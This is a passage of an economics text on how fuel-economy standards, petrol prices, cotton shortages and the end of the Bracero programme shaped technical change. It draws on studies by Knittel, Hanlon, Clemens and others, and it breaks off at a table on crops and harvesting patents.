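A carmaker that develops a better engine can use it to save fuel, make the car faster, or power a heavier car. The technological frontier is the set of best combinations of fuel economy, weight and power that the technology of the day allows. Fuel economy can rise because the frontier has shifted outwards, or because carmakers have moved along it by making cars lighter and less powerful.

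Knittel (2011), in *Automobiles on Steroids*, separated the two for American cars and light trucks. His data contain about 27,000 entries, each of them a version of a vehicle on sale in one year between 1980 and 2006. He fitted equations of this form:

ln(mpg) = T(year) + b₁·ln(weight) + b₂·ln(horsepower) + b₃·ln(torque) + controls + error

Torque is the engine's turning force, which matters most for towing. The controls in his main version account for diesel engines, manual gearboxes and lasting differences between manufacturers. The b terms come from comparing vehicles of different weight and power, and they describe movement along the frontier. T(year) has a separate value for each year and measures the shift in the frontier, which is how much further a vehicle of unchanged weight and power can travel on a gallon than in 1980.

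Because the equation uses logarithms, each b gives a percentage trade-off. For passenger cars, 10% less weight goes with about 4.2% more miles per gallon, and 10% less horsepower with about 2.6% more. Torque makes almost no measurable difference to fuel economy once the equation includes horsepower. For light trucks, 10% less weight goes with 3.6% more miles per gallon and 10% less torque with 3.0% more, while horsepower matters little. Knittel suggests that manufacturers tune truck engines for towing rather than acceleration.

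The average car for sale in 1980 weighed 3,042 pounds and had 111 horsepower. By 2006 it weighed 3,455 pounds and had 247 horsepower. Applying Knittel's estimates to these averages shows roughly how the technology changed.

| Change in the average car on offer, 1980–2006 | Estimated effect on mpg |
|---|---|
| Weight up 14% | −5% |
| Horsepower up 123% | −19% |
| Torque up 46% | −2% |
| Fewer diesels, and a shrinking advantage for manual gearboxes | −5% |
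| Shift of the frontier | +67% |
| All of these combined | +20% |
| Actual change | +18% |

Knittel summarises his results by saying that the fuel economy of cars and light trucks could have risen by nearly 60% if weight, horsepower and torque had stayed at their 1980 levels. That is somewhat less than the 67% from this version of the equation. Fuel economy actually rose by about 15%. With the available technology, fuel use per mile could have fallen by more than a third, but in the vehicles people bought it fell by 13%.

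The equation leaves out what each vehicle cost to make. If carmakers had spent more on fuel-saving parts every year, T would have risen even without technical progress. Knittel had no cost data, so he added each car's inflation-adjusted list price to the equation. The estimated shift for cars fell only from 67% to 65%. List prices are an imperfect guide to cost because they also include the maker's profit and the cost of unrelated parts such as seats and stereos, but a large hidden increase in spending would probably have lowered the estimate more.

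Another possible problem is that the trade-offs between fuel economy, weight and power changed, although charts of the 1980 and 2006 models suggest that they did not change much for cars. At 3,000 pounds, a 2006 car went roughly 10 miles further on a gallon than a 1980 one, and the improvement was similar at other weights. When Knittel fixed the trade-offs at their values from the first three years, he estimated improvements of 53% to 86% for cars, depending on the form of the equation. The size of the shift is therefore less certain than "nearly 60%" suggests. But the percentage of fuel economy lost to a given increase in weight or power was much more stable than fuel economy itself, and in that sense it was closer to a structural relationship.

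Knittel used the same estimates to calculate what later standards would require. The Bush administration had adopted a target of 35 mpg for 2020. With average technical progress and the 2006 mix of cars and trucks, new vehicles would reach 33.2 mpg by then if weight and power stopped growing, and 42.7 mpg if both returned to their 1980 levels. The target therefore required carmakers to reverse less than a quarter of the growth in weight and power since 1980. The Obama administration's target of 35.5 mpg for 2016 left less time for technology to improve and would have required them to reverse about half. Knittel presented these as technically feasible outcomes, not forecasts, because a forecast would also need to account for what buyers want.

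### What moved the frontier

The frontier for cars moved fastest in the early 1980s. Knittel estimates that it moved 3.5% a year while the car standard was rising, compared with an average of 1.87% a year over the whole period. Petrol was also expensive in those years, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the standard or the petrol price mattered.

He tried to separate them by comparing each year's shift with the real price of petrol and the change in the car standard. For cars, a doubling of the petrol price was associated with technical progress about 2.1 percentage points a year faster. A 10% tightening of the standard was associated with about 1.1 extra points in that year, though this estimate is only marginally significant. For light trucks, progress was unrelated to changes in the truck standard and more weakly linked to petrol prices than for cars.

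This is thin evidence for dividing the credit, and Knittel warns against relying on it too heavily. There are only 26 annual observations, and the standards tightened mostly while petrol was expensive. Congress also announced the early standards in advance, so Lucas's point about announced rules applies to engineers as well as investors. A firm that knew in 1975 what standard it had to meet in 1985 had reason to start its research long before the standard rose, and a comparison within each year would miss that effect.

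According to Knittel, Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins found in 1999 that both electricity prices and efficiency standards sped up technical progress in room air conditioners, but that gas prices had no such effect on gas water heaters. The car standards therefore plausibly encouraged some innovation, though not every product necessarily responds this way.

Much of the progress did not depend on rising standards or rising petrol prices. From 1985 to 2006, the frontier for cars advanced by about 1.6% a year, although the car standard was no higher at the end than at the beginning and petrol was mostly cheaper than in 1980. Advancing at that rate from 1980 onwards would have produced about four-fifths of the total progress by 2006. The remaining fifth is a rough estimate of the extra progress from high prices and rising standards together. This estimate would be too low if the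 later progress came partly from research in the 1970s, or from fuel taxes in Europe and Japan, where many of the same companies sell cars.

Part of the shift was the spread of known methods, which Hicks distinguished from invention. Front-wheel drive and fuel injection were both on sale before 1975. Front-wheel drive became common in the early 1980s, and fuel injection gradually replaced the carburettor. Variable valve timing, which adjusts when the engine's valves open and close to suit driving conditions, and hybrid engines came later. Knittel's T(year) combines the spread of old devices with the arrival of new ones.

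The price of petrol also affects which cars people buy from the existing range. Between 2004 and 2008 it rose by more than 70%, and the fuel economy of new cars rose by roughly 10%, according to Knittel, even though the standard for passenger cars had not increased since 1990.

### More light trucks

Light trucks made up roughly 20% of new passenger vehicles in 1980 and more than 51% in 2004. According to Knittel's figures, average fuel economy over those years rose by 19.8% for new cars and 15.7% for new light trucks, but by less than 6.5% for the two together because of this shift. The product mix also changed in the aluminium and haircuts example, but here it moved towards the product that uses more of the scarce input.

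Because light trucks had a lower standard than cars, average fuel economy could fall even if every maker complied. Suppose the standards are 27.5 mpg for cars and 21 mpg for light trucks, and every maker exactly meets them. If cars are 80% of sales, the combined average is 25.9 mpg. If their share falls to 49%, the average drops to 23.8 mpg and fuel use per mile rises by 9%.

CAFE made the shift to trucks more profitable, though the shift might have occurred anyway, since petrol was cheap and many families liked SUVs. The definition of a light truck was loose enough that carmakers could design vehicles to meet it. A vehicle could qualify if it had three rows of seats, or if it had all-wheel drive and met a few other conditions.

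Resources for the Future's *How Much Do Regulations for Fuel Economy and Emissions Incentivize the Production* estimates that, by 2022, a maker that could turn a car into a light truck without altering its fuel economy or performance would have gained compliance credits worth about $3,100. Makers earn these credits when they do better than their targets, and until now they could sell them to other makers. Buyers were willing to pay about $8,900 extra for all-wheel drive, which captures some of a light truck's appeal. Demand was therefore the stronger influence, but $3,100 per vehicle is enough to affect a decision about a model close to the boundary between car and light truck.

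The Department of Transportation says tighter vehicle definitions will remove the incentive to "add equipment and alter designs for classification purposes", according to The Pulse of NH's *Trump administration rolls back fuel economy standards for automakers*. The department argues that the old definitions discouraged carmakers from building hatchbacks, estate cars and smaller vehicles in general.

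### Larger vehicles under size-based standards

A carmaker can meet a single standard for all cars by selling smaller ones. The Department of Transportation worried that small cars were more dangerous in a crash, so it made each vehicle's target depend on its footprint, the area between the four points where the tyres touch the ground. Larger vehicles received easier targets. Resources for the Future dates the size-based system to 2012.

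Regulators elsewhere have based targets on weight instead of footprint. According to Resources for the Future's *Research Questions for the Midterm CAFE Review*, one argument for footprint is that it rewards makers for using lighter materials. Under a weight-based rule, a lighter car gets a tougher target, which cancels some of the benefit. But footprint has a similar weakness, because a maker can get an easier target by moving the wheels further apart.

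*Design incentives to increase vehicle size* (Whitefoot and Skerlos, 2012) simulated how automakers in the American market would respond to the standards. Firms in the model could change a vehicle's dimensions, add fuel-saving technology, or sacrifice acceleration for fuel economy. In nearly all the simulations, the average vehicle grew by 2–32%, which reduced the expected fuel-economy improvement by 1–4 mpg and raised carbon dioxide emissions from the new vehicles by 5–15%. The incentive to enlarge vehicles disappeared only when buyers cared very little about size and a great deal about acceleration.

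The actual outcome was near the bottom of that range. The average footprint grew by about 4% between 2011 and 2022, according to Resources for the Future, while cars fell from about 65% of sales to 40%. EPA estimated that the growth in size and the shift to trucks together raised average emission rates by about 10%. Not all of this was due to the standards. Enlarging a vehicle from 45 to 55 square feet earned about $2,700 in credits, but buyers valued the extra space at about $12,000.

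Japan provides better evidence of cause and effect because its fuel-economy targets fall in steps as weight rises. A car just above a step faces an easier target than one a few kilograms lighter, although buyers would hardly notice the difference in weight. Sales data published by the University of Chicago show models clustered just above the steps, a pattern that is hard to explain without the rule. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated that the policy, though meant to save fuel, had made about 10% of Japanese vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average.

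A flat standard would avoid the incentive to make cars larger, but some makers would find it much harder to meet than others. If makers can trade credits, those that specialise in large vehicles can buy them from those that specialise in small ones. *Size-based standards incentivize automakers to increase size of cars, study finds* (High, 2018) reports research that found footprint rules less effective and more costly than a flat standard with trading.

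### Test results and road results in Europe

Fuel-economy rules depend on laboratory tests, and a maker can improve the test result without improving the car. The European Union limits the carbon dioxide that new cars emit per kilometre, which is proportional to the fuel they burn. Until 2017 it measured these emissions on a gentle driving cycle with many tolerances. Engineers could pump up the tyres, tape over gaps in the bodywork and start with a fully charged battery, which lowered the official figure without saving the buyer any fuel.

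Mathias Reynaert, in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (2021), examined European car sales from 1998 to 2011. Official emissions from new cars fell by 14%. He attributed the reduction caused by the standard to new technology and gaming of the emissions test, and concluded that the policy missed its emissions target.

In *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (2021), Reynaert and Sallee compared official ratings with drivers' actual fuel use and found that gaming had increased sharply. They argued that a misleading rating may lead someone to choose the wrong car, but that gaming is also cheaper than real improvement, and competition passes some of the saving on to buyers through lower prices. In their simulations, buyers usually gained overall, although this gain did not serve the government's aim of saving fuel.

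The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, estimated that the gap between cars' fuel consumption in tests and on the road grew from under 10% in 2001 to about 40% by the mid-2010s. Such an increase can cancel out an entire improvement in test results. If a car's test consumption falls from 100 to 80 while the gap widens from 10% to 40%, its road consumption rises from 110 to 112.

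American compliance tests are also unrealistic, because the law requires procedures that EPA says no longer reflect real driving. The agency publishes separate estimates that allow for cold weather, higher speeds and harder acceleration, and the 27.2 mpg figure for 2024 is one of them. However, a constant percentage gap between test and road results would not affect the percentage improvement, so an outdated test distorts the measured improvement less than a widening gap does.

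### Extra driving

A car that uses less fuel per mile is cheaper to drive, so its owner may drive further. Economists call this the rebound effect and usually express it as the share of the expected fuel saving that extra driving cancels. Its size depends on how much people change their driving when the cost per mile changes. If fuel per mile falls by 20% and nobody drives more, fuel use also falls by 20%. If each 1% drop in fuel cost per mile raises driving by 0.1%, people drive about 2.3% more and fuel use falls by 18.2%.

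In *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel* (2007), Kenneth Small and Kurt Van Dender used data on American states from 1966 to 2001 to estimate how much of the fuel saved by more efficient cars was offset by extra driving. The average was 4.5% in the short run and 22.2% in the long run. The share fell as incomes rose and petrol got cheaper, because the cost of fuel then mattered less to people deciding whether to make a trip. At the incomes and prices of 1997–2001, it was 2.2% in the short run and 10.7% in the long run.

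The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets the CAFE standards, assumed a rebound of 20% when it weakened them in 2020 and 10% when it strengthened them in 2022.

These estimates concern cars that differ only in their fuel use, but a standard may also change other features. Jeremy West, Mark Hoekstra, Jonathan Meer and colleagues studied this possibility in *Vehicle Miles (Not) Traveled* (2017), using the American "Cash for Clunkers" programme of 2009, which subsidised people who replaced an old car with a more economical one. They compared households whose old cars were just inefficient enough to qualify with households whose cars were slightly too efficient. The qualifying households bought more economical cars, which were also smaller and less powerful, and drove no further than the others. People may well drive less in a car they enjoy less. The rebound is therefore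 likely to be larger when makers meet a standard with better technology than when they meet it by making cars smaller and less powerful.

Even if extra driving offsets 22% of the fuel saving, most of the saving remains. Increases in vehicle weight and power and the shift to light trucks offset far more of it.

### The rules in late 2026

On 30 September 2026, NHTSA published a rule that weakens the standards, which took effect on 30 November. National Law Review's *A New Road Ahead* (2026) gives the required average for model year 2031 as 34.9 mpg, down from 49.3 mpg under the previous rule. Other reports put the previous requirement at 50.4 mpg. From model year 2030, NHTSA will count many SUVs and minivans as passenger cars. Automakers can no longer sell each other credits earned in model year 2028 or later.

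Congress also reduced the fine for missing the target to zero in July 2025. NHTSA's *Corporate Average Fuel Economy* page lists earlier rates of $5.50 and $14 per vehicle for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the target, so a maker that fell one mile per gallon short owed $55 or $140 per vehicle. In February 2026, EPA also abolished its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, which had worked alongside CAFE.

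The new rule may not survive legal challenges. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit by 26 states, counties and cities in *Attorney General Ellison files lawsuit challenging Trump Administration’s illegal rollback* (2026). Environmental groups have also sued, while the main carmakers' association supports the government in court. According to Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* (2026), the Department of Transportation expects the rule to save carmakers $1,289 per vehicle and cost owners more than $1,600 in extra fuel over the vehicle's life. The department also projects 4.6% more petrol use through 2050 than under the previous standards.

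That projection doesn't mean that new vehicles will get less efficient, since the previous standards would have required very large improvements. The two sides disagree about whether new vehicles will get less efficient than current ones. Center for Biological Diversity's *Trump Administration Sued Over Fuel Economy Rollback* (2026) argues that the rule would allow the vehicles of 2031 to be less efficient than those of 2024. According to Financial Express' *US eases fuel economy rules*, the department puts the 2024 average at 30.1 mpg, which is below the new target. The two sides may be treating electric cars differently. NHTSA ignored electric cars when it set the standards, while EPA calculates that the 2024 average would be 1.7 mpg lower without electric cars and plug-in hybrids.

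It is too early to see how carmakers will respond to the 2026 rule. The best available guide is the period from 1987 to 2004, when the car standard hardly changed and petrol was mostly cheap. Knittel's estimates imply that technology would have improved fuel economy by about 28% over that period if vehicles' weight and power had stayed the same, but the average new vehicle used slightly more fuel per mile in 2004 than in 1987. Carmakers kept what they had learned about efficient engines and used further progress to sell heavier and more powerful vehicles. From 2004, petrol prices rose, followed by the standards, and fuel economy, weight and power all increased.

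This history suggests that technical knowledge persists when a standard stops tightening, but the fuel savings from new technology may not. The standard stayed in force after 1987, backed by fines, which probably limited the decline. Carmakers face no comparable restraint in 2026, but petrol costs close to $4.50 a gallon because of the conflict over the Strait of Hormuz, which gives buyers a reason to want economical cars. If fuel economy holds up over the next few years, it will be difficult to tell whether the earlier gains lasted or high petrol prices replaced the standard.

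Carmakers also have to guess how long the relaxation will last. NPR points out that a future administration could change the rules again, and American makers hope to sell in countries that may have stricter ones. A company that expects strict standards to return has a reason to keep developing efficient engines, even if it puts them in larger cars. But Sue Helper, an economist at Case Western Reserve University, told NPR that the relaxation would slow progress and give American makers less practice in building the cars people will want.

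## British cotton spinning during the American Civil War

In 1861 cotton textiles were Britain's largest manufacturing industry and its largest export, although the country grew no cotton. In 1860 the United States had supplied 77% of Britain's raw cotton, India 17%, and Brazil and Egypt about 3% each. When war cut off most of the American supply, spinners could turn to Indian cotton, which was similar but worse. By contrast, users of fossil energy in the 1970s had almost nothing to replace it with from one year to the next.

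The theory of directed technical change predicts that scarcity's effect on invention depends on whether inputs are substitutes. If they are, inventors should improve the use of the more abundant one. Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) tested this prediction with British patents and cotton prices.

### The shortage

The American Civil War began in April 1861, and the Union immediately declared a blockade of Southern ports. The blockade was ineffective at first but tightened as the Union navy grew. The Confederate government also restricted exports, hoping that a shortage would force Britain to intervene. At least 70,000 bales of American cotton still got through each year. The British government left the market almost entirely alone, which makes the effects of the shortage easier to isolate.

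The industry employed about 457,000 people in England and Wales, over 80% of them in Lancashire and Cheshire. Output fell by as much as half. *Recessions, Mortality, and Migration Bias* (Arthi, Beach and Hanlon, 2022) reports that roughly 500,000 people in the cotton districts depended on relief in the winter of 1862. Local Poor Law boards, which administered public relief, supported over 270,000 of them, and private charities supported the rest. Many others left to look for work, and the population of the districts fell by at least 2.2%.

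In 1963 Eugene Brady argued that mills cut production because they had glutted the market with cloth in 1860–61. His evidence was that stocks of raw cotton stayed high relative to imports during the war. Hanlon replies that the ratio is misleading because imports collapsed and stocks shrank too. A glut of cloth would also have lowered the price of raw cotton, which instead rose dramatically. The glut may have contributed to the slump early on, but it can't explain the whole slump.

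### Why Indian cotton was a poor replacement

Raw cotton goes through several machines before spinning. A gin pulls the fibres off the seeds, usually in the country that grew the cotton. At the mill, an opener loosens the compressed fibres, a scutcher beats out dirt, and a carding machine separates the fibres and finishes the cleaning.

Indian cotton caused problems at every stage. The seeds were unusually small and clung to the fibres. The churka, the traditional hand-operated Indian gin, often failed to remove them. The American saw gin cut up the fibres, which were already shorter than American ones and harder to spin. Indian plants were leafier, so pickers gathered more rubbish with the cotton. Middlemen added dirt or salt water to increase the weight, and exporters compressed the bales tightly for the long voyage.

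Mills therefore lost more of the cotton they bought. Using figures that William Forwood published in 1870, Hanlon estimates that spinners wasted about 22% of the weight of Indian cotton in 1862, compared with 9.6% for other cotton, most of it American. He got these rates by assuming that the larger share of Indian cotton caused the whole increase in waste between 1860 and 1862. These rates imply the following quantities.

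| | 1860 | 1862 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian share of cotton used by British mills | 7% | 59% | |
| All raw cotton per pound of yarn | 1.12 lb | 1.20 lb | +8% |
| Non-Indian cotton per pound of yarn | 1.04 lb | 0.49 lb | −53% |

The shortage cut the non-Indian cotton in a pound of yarn by more than half, but mills used more cotton in total to make each pound, so they were wasting more.

By 1866–68 the waste rate for Indian cotton had fallen to between 15.5% and 17.9%. That was 19–30% lower than in 1862, but because most of the cotton already ended up as yarn, mills needed only 5–8% less of it per pound of yarn. The waste rate for other cotton stayed at about 10%, so there is no sign that mills had learned to get more yarn out of American cotton. Indian cotton may also have been unusually impure in 1862, which would explain part of the improvement. In April of that year a Bombay newspaper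 complained that high prices had encouraged traders to adulterate their cotton even more.

### Patents for gins, openers and carding machines

Hanlon built a database of 118,863 British patents from 1855 to 1883, using about 1,500 pages of printed records. His main comparison covered 22 types of technology for preparing and spinning cotton between 1855 and 1876. Three of them dealt with the main difficulties of Indian cotton: gins; openers and scutchers suitable for cotton; and devices for removing dirt in carding machines. He read the abstracts of all 331 opener and scutcher patents to exclude those meant for flax, rags and other materials. The other 19 types, including spindles and bobbins, were the comparison group.

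Before the war, the three technologies related to Indian cotton accounted for about 4–6% of these patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and had fallen back to 6% by 1867. Patents for weaving and finishing did not increase, which makes sense because the cotton was already clean by those stages.

Hanlon measured the change with this equation:

ln(patents) = technology effect + period effect + β·(related to Indian cotton, during the war) + error

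The technology effect accounts for some machines always attracting more patents than others, and the period effect accounts for changes common to all 22 types. Hanlon estimated β at 1.127, which means the war roughly tripled patenting in the three technologies relative to the others (e^1.127 ≈ 3.1). Separate estimates in his supplement to the article imply that patenting rose by a factor of about 5.5 for gins, 2.9 for dirt removal in carding and 1.8 for openers and scutchers, though he calls these only suggestive.

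With only three affected technologies, the result could be a coincidence. Hanlon therefore repeated the calculation for all 1,540 possible sets of three technologies, and almost none showed an effect as large as the three affected ones did. Under a much more conservative test, the probability of getting such a result by chance was 4.4%.

He also used renewals to check the quality of the extra patents. An owner had to pay £50 after three years to keep a patent in force, and fewer than 18% did. Renewed patents related to Indian cotton rose almost fourfold relative to other renewed patents, though this estimate is less certain, with a p-value of 0.125 on the conservative test. The increase includes patents that came up for renewal after the war, so some owners evidently still thought their machines were worth protecting.

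Inventors responded within a year. Patents for dirt removal in carding rose first, those for openers and scutchers peaked in 1862–63, and those for gins peaked in 1863–64. A mill could adapt a carding machine by changing some parts. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker in Bolton, received 53 orders during the war to alter at least 1,085 carding machines in total. It had received no such orders in the five months before the war.

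Gins took longer because they often had to be entirely new machines, and British firms had little experience of making them. American growers had used American gins, and Indian growers had used simple local ones. Dobson & Barlow's surviving records show no gin production before the war, but the firm then went through four designs in four years. It apparently started with designs that anyone could copy and was patenting its own a year or two later. It filed a gin patent in November 1863 and introduced a new hand gin that December.

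Many people in Britain expected the shortage to outlast the war, which probably encouraged this investment. They doubted that the South could grow as much cotton without slavery. In August 1862 *The Economist* wrote that Southern production might be smaller and costlier "for some time to come and perhaps for ever".

The burst of invention ended soon after the war, but a rise in invention can outlast its original cause. *Imperial Threads*, a study of Spanish textile patents, finds that protected colonial markets raised cotton patenting in the late nineteenth century, and that a significant share of the increase came after Spain lost those colonies in 1898. The Spanish inventors, however, were responding to a larger market for cloth rather than a scarce material.

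### The price of Indian cotton

India's share of British cotton imports rose from 17% in 1860 to 74% in 1862. All cotton became more expensive, but Indian cotton became much more plentiful relative to American cotton, which would normally lower its relative price. New machines that get more out of Indian cotton have the opposite effect, because spinners will pay more for it. If this effect is strong enough, the relative price recovers completely, or even rises, while the relative supply is still high. Acemoglu called this outcome strong induced bias.

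To look for it, Hanlon collected prices from *The Economist* for 1852–75 and compared a standard grade of Indian cotton with a low grade of American cotton. His estimates imply these ratios:

| Period | Price of Indian cotton (American = 100) |
|---|---|
| 1852–58 average | 84 |
| 1860 | 91 |
| 1861 | 82 |
| 1862 | 76 |
| 1863 | 88 |
| 1864 | 83 |
| 1865 | 84 |
| 1866–73 average | 90 |
| 1874–75 average | 79 |

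The relative price fell as Indian cotton replaced American cotton, then began a sustained recovery in October 1862. It returned to its 1850s average but, on an annual basis, not to its high 1860 level. Whether it recovered completely during the war therefore depends on which pre-war years it is compared with.

An earlier disruption shows why even a partial recovery in the relative price of Indian cotton is surprising. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the supply of Indian cotton on the British market fell from 680,500 bales that year to 361,000 in 1858, and its relative price rose, as expected. The relative price was about as high in 1866, even though the supply was 1.87 million bales.

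Hanlon also compared Indian cotton with Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which became more plentiful relative to American cotton too, but in quantities too small to attract much invention. Their prices relative to American cotton fell and mostly stayed low. In 1865 the Indian price ratio was back at its 1850s average, while the Brazilian and Egyptian ratios averaged about 24 points below theirs.

### Why the two cottons had to be close substitutes

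In Acemoglu's model, the relative price of an input depends on its relative quantity and on the relative quality of the technology for using it. With σ as the elasticity of substitution between Indian and American cotton:

relative price ∝ (relative technology)^((σ − 1)/σ) × (relative quantity)^(−1/σ)

In the long run, inventors respond to the quantities, so that relative technology ∝ (relative quantity)^(σ − 1). Substituting this into the first equation gives:

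relative price ∝ (relative quantity)^(σ − 2)

A higher relative quantity of Indian cotton therefore raises its relative price in the long run only if σ is above two. The table shows the effect of doubling that relative quantity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Change in relative price, old technology | Change after technology adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −37% | −29% |
| 2 | −29% | 0% |
| 3 | −21% | +100% |

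When Indian and American cotton are close substitutes, a larger supply of Indian cotton lowers its price only a little. The market for machines that process Indian cotton then grows almost in proportion to the quantity, so inventors can earn a large reward. An elasticity of substitution between one and two would be enough to direct invention towards Indian cotton, but not to restore its price fully.

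In 2003, Douglas Irwin estimated the elasticity at 1.96, using a method that Hanlon thinks biases the estimate downwards. Hanlon made his own estimates using American weather from 1837 to 1860. A longer growing season produced a larger American crop for reasons unrelated to British demand, so he could use the price response to measure how easily spinners switched between the two cottons. His estimates range from 13 to 55, and even the lowest confidence limit is 5.5. They are imprecise because they rest on only 24 annual observations, and he doesn't treat them as a structural test of the theory.

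The wartime figures also point to a high elasticity of substitution. Mills' use of Indian cotton relative to all other cotton rose about 19-fold between 1860 and 1862, while its relative price fell by only 17%. If technology did not change, the elasticity was at least 16. With an elasticity of two, the relative price would have fallen by 77%. This calculation may overstate the elasticity, because cotton keeps for about a year and its price partly reflects expected future supplies.

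A high elasticity meets the condition for strong induced bias, but at an elasticity of 16, the model's long-run formula predicts an implausibly large rise in the price of Indian cotton, far beyond a return to its old level. Four years may have been too short for technology to adjust fully. The price data support the direction of the model's prediction much better than its size.

### Other explanations for the recovery

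If the two cottons were such close substitutes, a small improvement could have restored the relative price of Indian cotton. Raising the ratio from 76 to 84 would have required spinners to get only about 10% more value from Indian cotton relative to American cotton. They could have gained some of this by buying openers and scutchers already on sale, or by learning to adjust their existing machines. Such changes would have raised demand for Indian cotton without any new invention.

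The comparison with Brazilian and Egyptian cotton makes it likely that something specific to Indian cotton raised its price, but that could have been new inventions, wider use of old ones, or both. Mills' existing machines already suited the high-quality Brazilian and Egyptian cottons, so neither change would have raised their prices much.

The timing is also a difficulty for Hanlon's explanation, because the price began to recover in October 1862, before patents peaked and long before most new gins could have reached India. Hanlon answers that inventors had already patented many improvements to carding machines and openers, and that traders who could store cotton would have expected more. This is plausible, but he has no direct evidence of what traders expected.

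Hanlon considers learning by doing a serious alternative explanation for the patents. As machine makers switched to equipment for Indian cotton, they may have found improvements through practice, without deliberately redirecting their research. He leaves this open. He thinks it less likely that inventors were trying to reduce waste in general, because patents for combing machines, which also produced a lot of waste, did not increase.

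Some of the increase in gin patents, the largest of the three increases, may have had another cause, a general shortage of gins. Many of the world's gins were stuck in the American South, so every other cotton-growing country needed more. Dobson & Barlow shipped gins to Egypt, Turkey, Syria and Brazil, as well as to British traders who probably sold them on to India. This explanation doesn't apply to openers and carding machines, which stayed in Britain's mills but also attracted more patents.

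Changes in the quality of Indian cotton are a less convincing explanation for the price recovery, because the quoted prices are for a fixed grade. There is strong evidence that invention shifted towards Indian cotton, but weaker evidence that invention alone restored its price.

### Output and the return to American cotton

Output did not recover during the war, but it rebounded almost as soon as the war ended and imports returned. Arthi and colleagues conclude that the new supplies from India, Egypt and Brazil, together with the new technology, were too small to make up for the lost American cotton. By reducing waste, the new machines got 5–8% more yarn from each pound of Indian cotton, which could not offset a fall in output of up to half.

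Britain returned to American cotton slowly after the war. According to Hanlon, imports of American cotton remained low through 1870, and imports of Indian cotton stayed high until the mid-1870s. By the late 1870s India's share of British cotton imports had returned to its pre-war level. The new machines had made Indian cotton easier to use but did not lead British spinners to prefer it permanently.

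India's total cotton exports nevertheless stayed high until the drought and famine of 1876–78. The Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, diverted much of the crop to continental Europe. Because British firms supplied spinning machinery worldwide, Hanlon suggests that the wartime inventions may have most benefited spinners in continental Europe, Japan, China and India, who relied more on Indian cotton than Lancashire did.

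## American farms after the end of the Bracero programme

New inventions and wider use of old machines may both have raised the price of Indian cotton in the 1860s, and the records don't separate their effects. American farming in the 1960s allows a better comparison. At the end of 1964 the United States stopped admitting Mexican seasonal workers under the Bracero programme, so growers of many crops lost workers at the same time. Harvesting machines were already on sale for some of these crops but not for others.

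Two studies examine the effects of the programme's end. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Clemens, Lewis and Postel, 2018) compared farm wages in states that had relied on Mexican workers with wages in states that had not. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* (San, 2023) compared patents for crops that had relied on these workers to different degrees.

The programme began in August 1942 as a wartime agreement between the US and Mexican governments. It let Mexican labourers, known as braceros, work legally in the United States, usually for six weeks to six months. After the war, nearly all worked on farms. According to San, the programme admitted over four million workers. About 460,000 came in the peak year of 1956, but about 180,000 in 1964, when they made up roughly 11% of the seasonal farm workforce.

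Opponents argued that braceros held down the pay of American farm workers. A sociologist from Berkeley told Congress that it had repealed the law of supply and demand by extending the programme. The main evidence came from a commission that the Labor Secretary set up in 1959. Clemens and colleagues point out that the commission relied mostly on anecdotes about employers underpaying braceros. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration made growers offer braceros at least the average wage in their state, which was well above the local wage in some areas. The Johnson administration ended the programme on 31 December 1964 to raise pay and employment for Americans.

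### What happened to farm wages

Clemens and colleagues compiled the first state-by-state counts of braceros from government archives. In 1955, braceros made up more than 20% of hired seasonal workers in each of six states, including California and Texas, and averaged about a third across the six. Seventeen states had smaller shares, and 23 had no braceros.

"Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy" first calculates how much farm wages should have risen in a state where braceros were 30% of the seasonal workforce. The predicted rise was about 12% if farmers kept their methods and crops, and about 3% if they kept both but could buy more of the equipment they already used.

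Wages rose at about the same rate in states with many braceros as in those with few, and faster in states with none. For a state with a 30% bracero share, the main estimate implies that the end of the programme lowered hourly wages by 2.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.3% to +1.4%. Both predictions lie outside that interval. In 1966 the Labor Secretary claimed success because farm wages had risen after the programme ended, but he did not compare the affected states with the others.

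The evidence on employment is weaker. Clemens and colleagues found no sign that farmers hired more Americans, but their estimate for the same 30% state is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter.

Farms can lose workers without wages rising. Suppose a district has 100 equal tomato fields. Picking a field takes ten workers by hand, or five with a harvester that costs $60 per field to rent. The two methods cost the same when the wage is $12 per worker. With 900 workers, farmers pick 80 fields by hand and 20 by machine. If 270 workers leave, farmers pick 26 fields by hand and 74 by machine. They still harvest the whole crop with 30% fewer workers, and the wage stays at $12 because at any higher wage the farmers still picking by hand would rent harvesters too. This holds only down to 500 workers, the number needed to pick every field by machine.

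Labour per field falls by 30% in this example without any new invention. Clemens and colleagues use "technical advance" to mean both creating a technology and adopting an existing one, so their results can seem to be stronger evidence of invention than they are.

The number of braceros had already fallen by about 60% between 1956 and 1964. If wages rose during those years, comparing wages before and after 1965 would miss part of the effect. Clemens and colleagues therefore looked at wages while the programme was running, and found no tendency for them to rise as bracero numbers fell. Their results also changed little when they moved the start of the restriction to 1962.

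### Tomatoes, lettuce and other crops

Tomato picking employed more braceros than any other task. Harvesting machines had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the output of each worker, but few growers used them at first. When the programme ended, the machine-picked share of California's tomatoes jumped immediately. Ohio, which never had more than 74 braceros, saw no such jump. The comparison is only suggestive because no other states have figures over time, but the timing in California is hard to explain without the end of the programme.

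The machines were too rough for fresh-market tomatoes, which made up about a fifth of production. If growers harvested all the rest by machine, and every tomato took the same labour to pick by hand, average harvest labour per tonne would fall by 40%.

California's growers could respond quickly because the University of California had done research on the harvester while labour was still plentiful. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, an article in the agricultural economics magazine *Choices*, reports that the university was later sued for spending public money on developing the machine.

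The table's entries on machines and production come from Clemens and colleagues, and its figures for foreign labour and harvesting patents come from San. "Production" means output in states that had relied on braceros, compared with output in other states.

| Crop | Foreign share of seasonal work, 1964 | Machines in 1964 | Production after 1964 | Patents a year, 1948–64 and 1965–85 |
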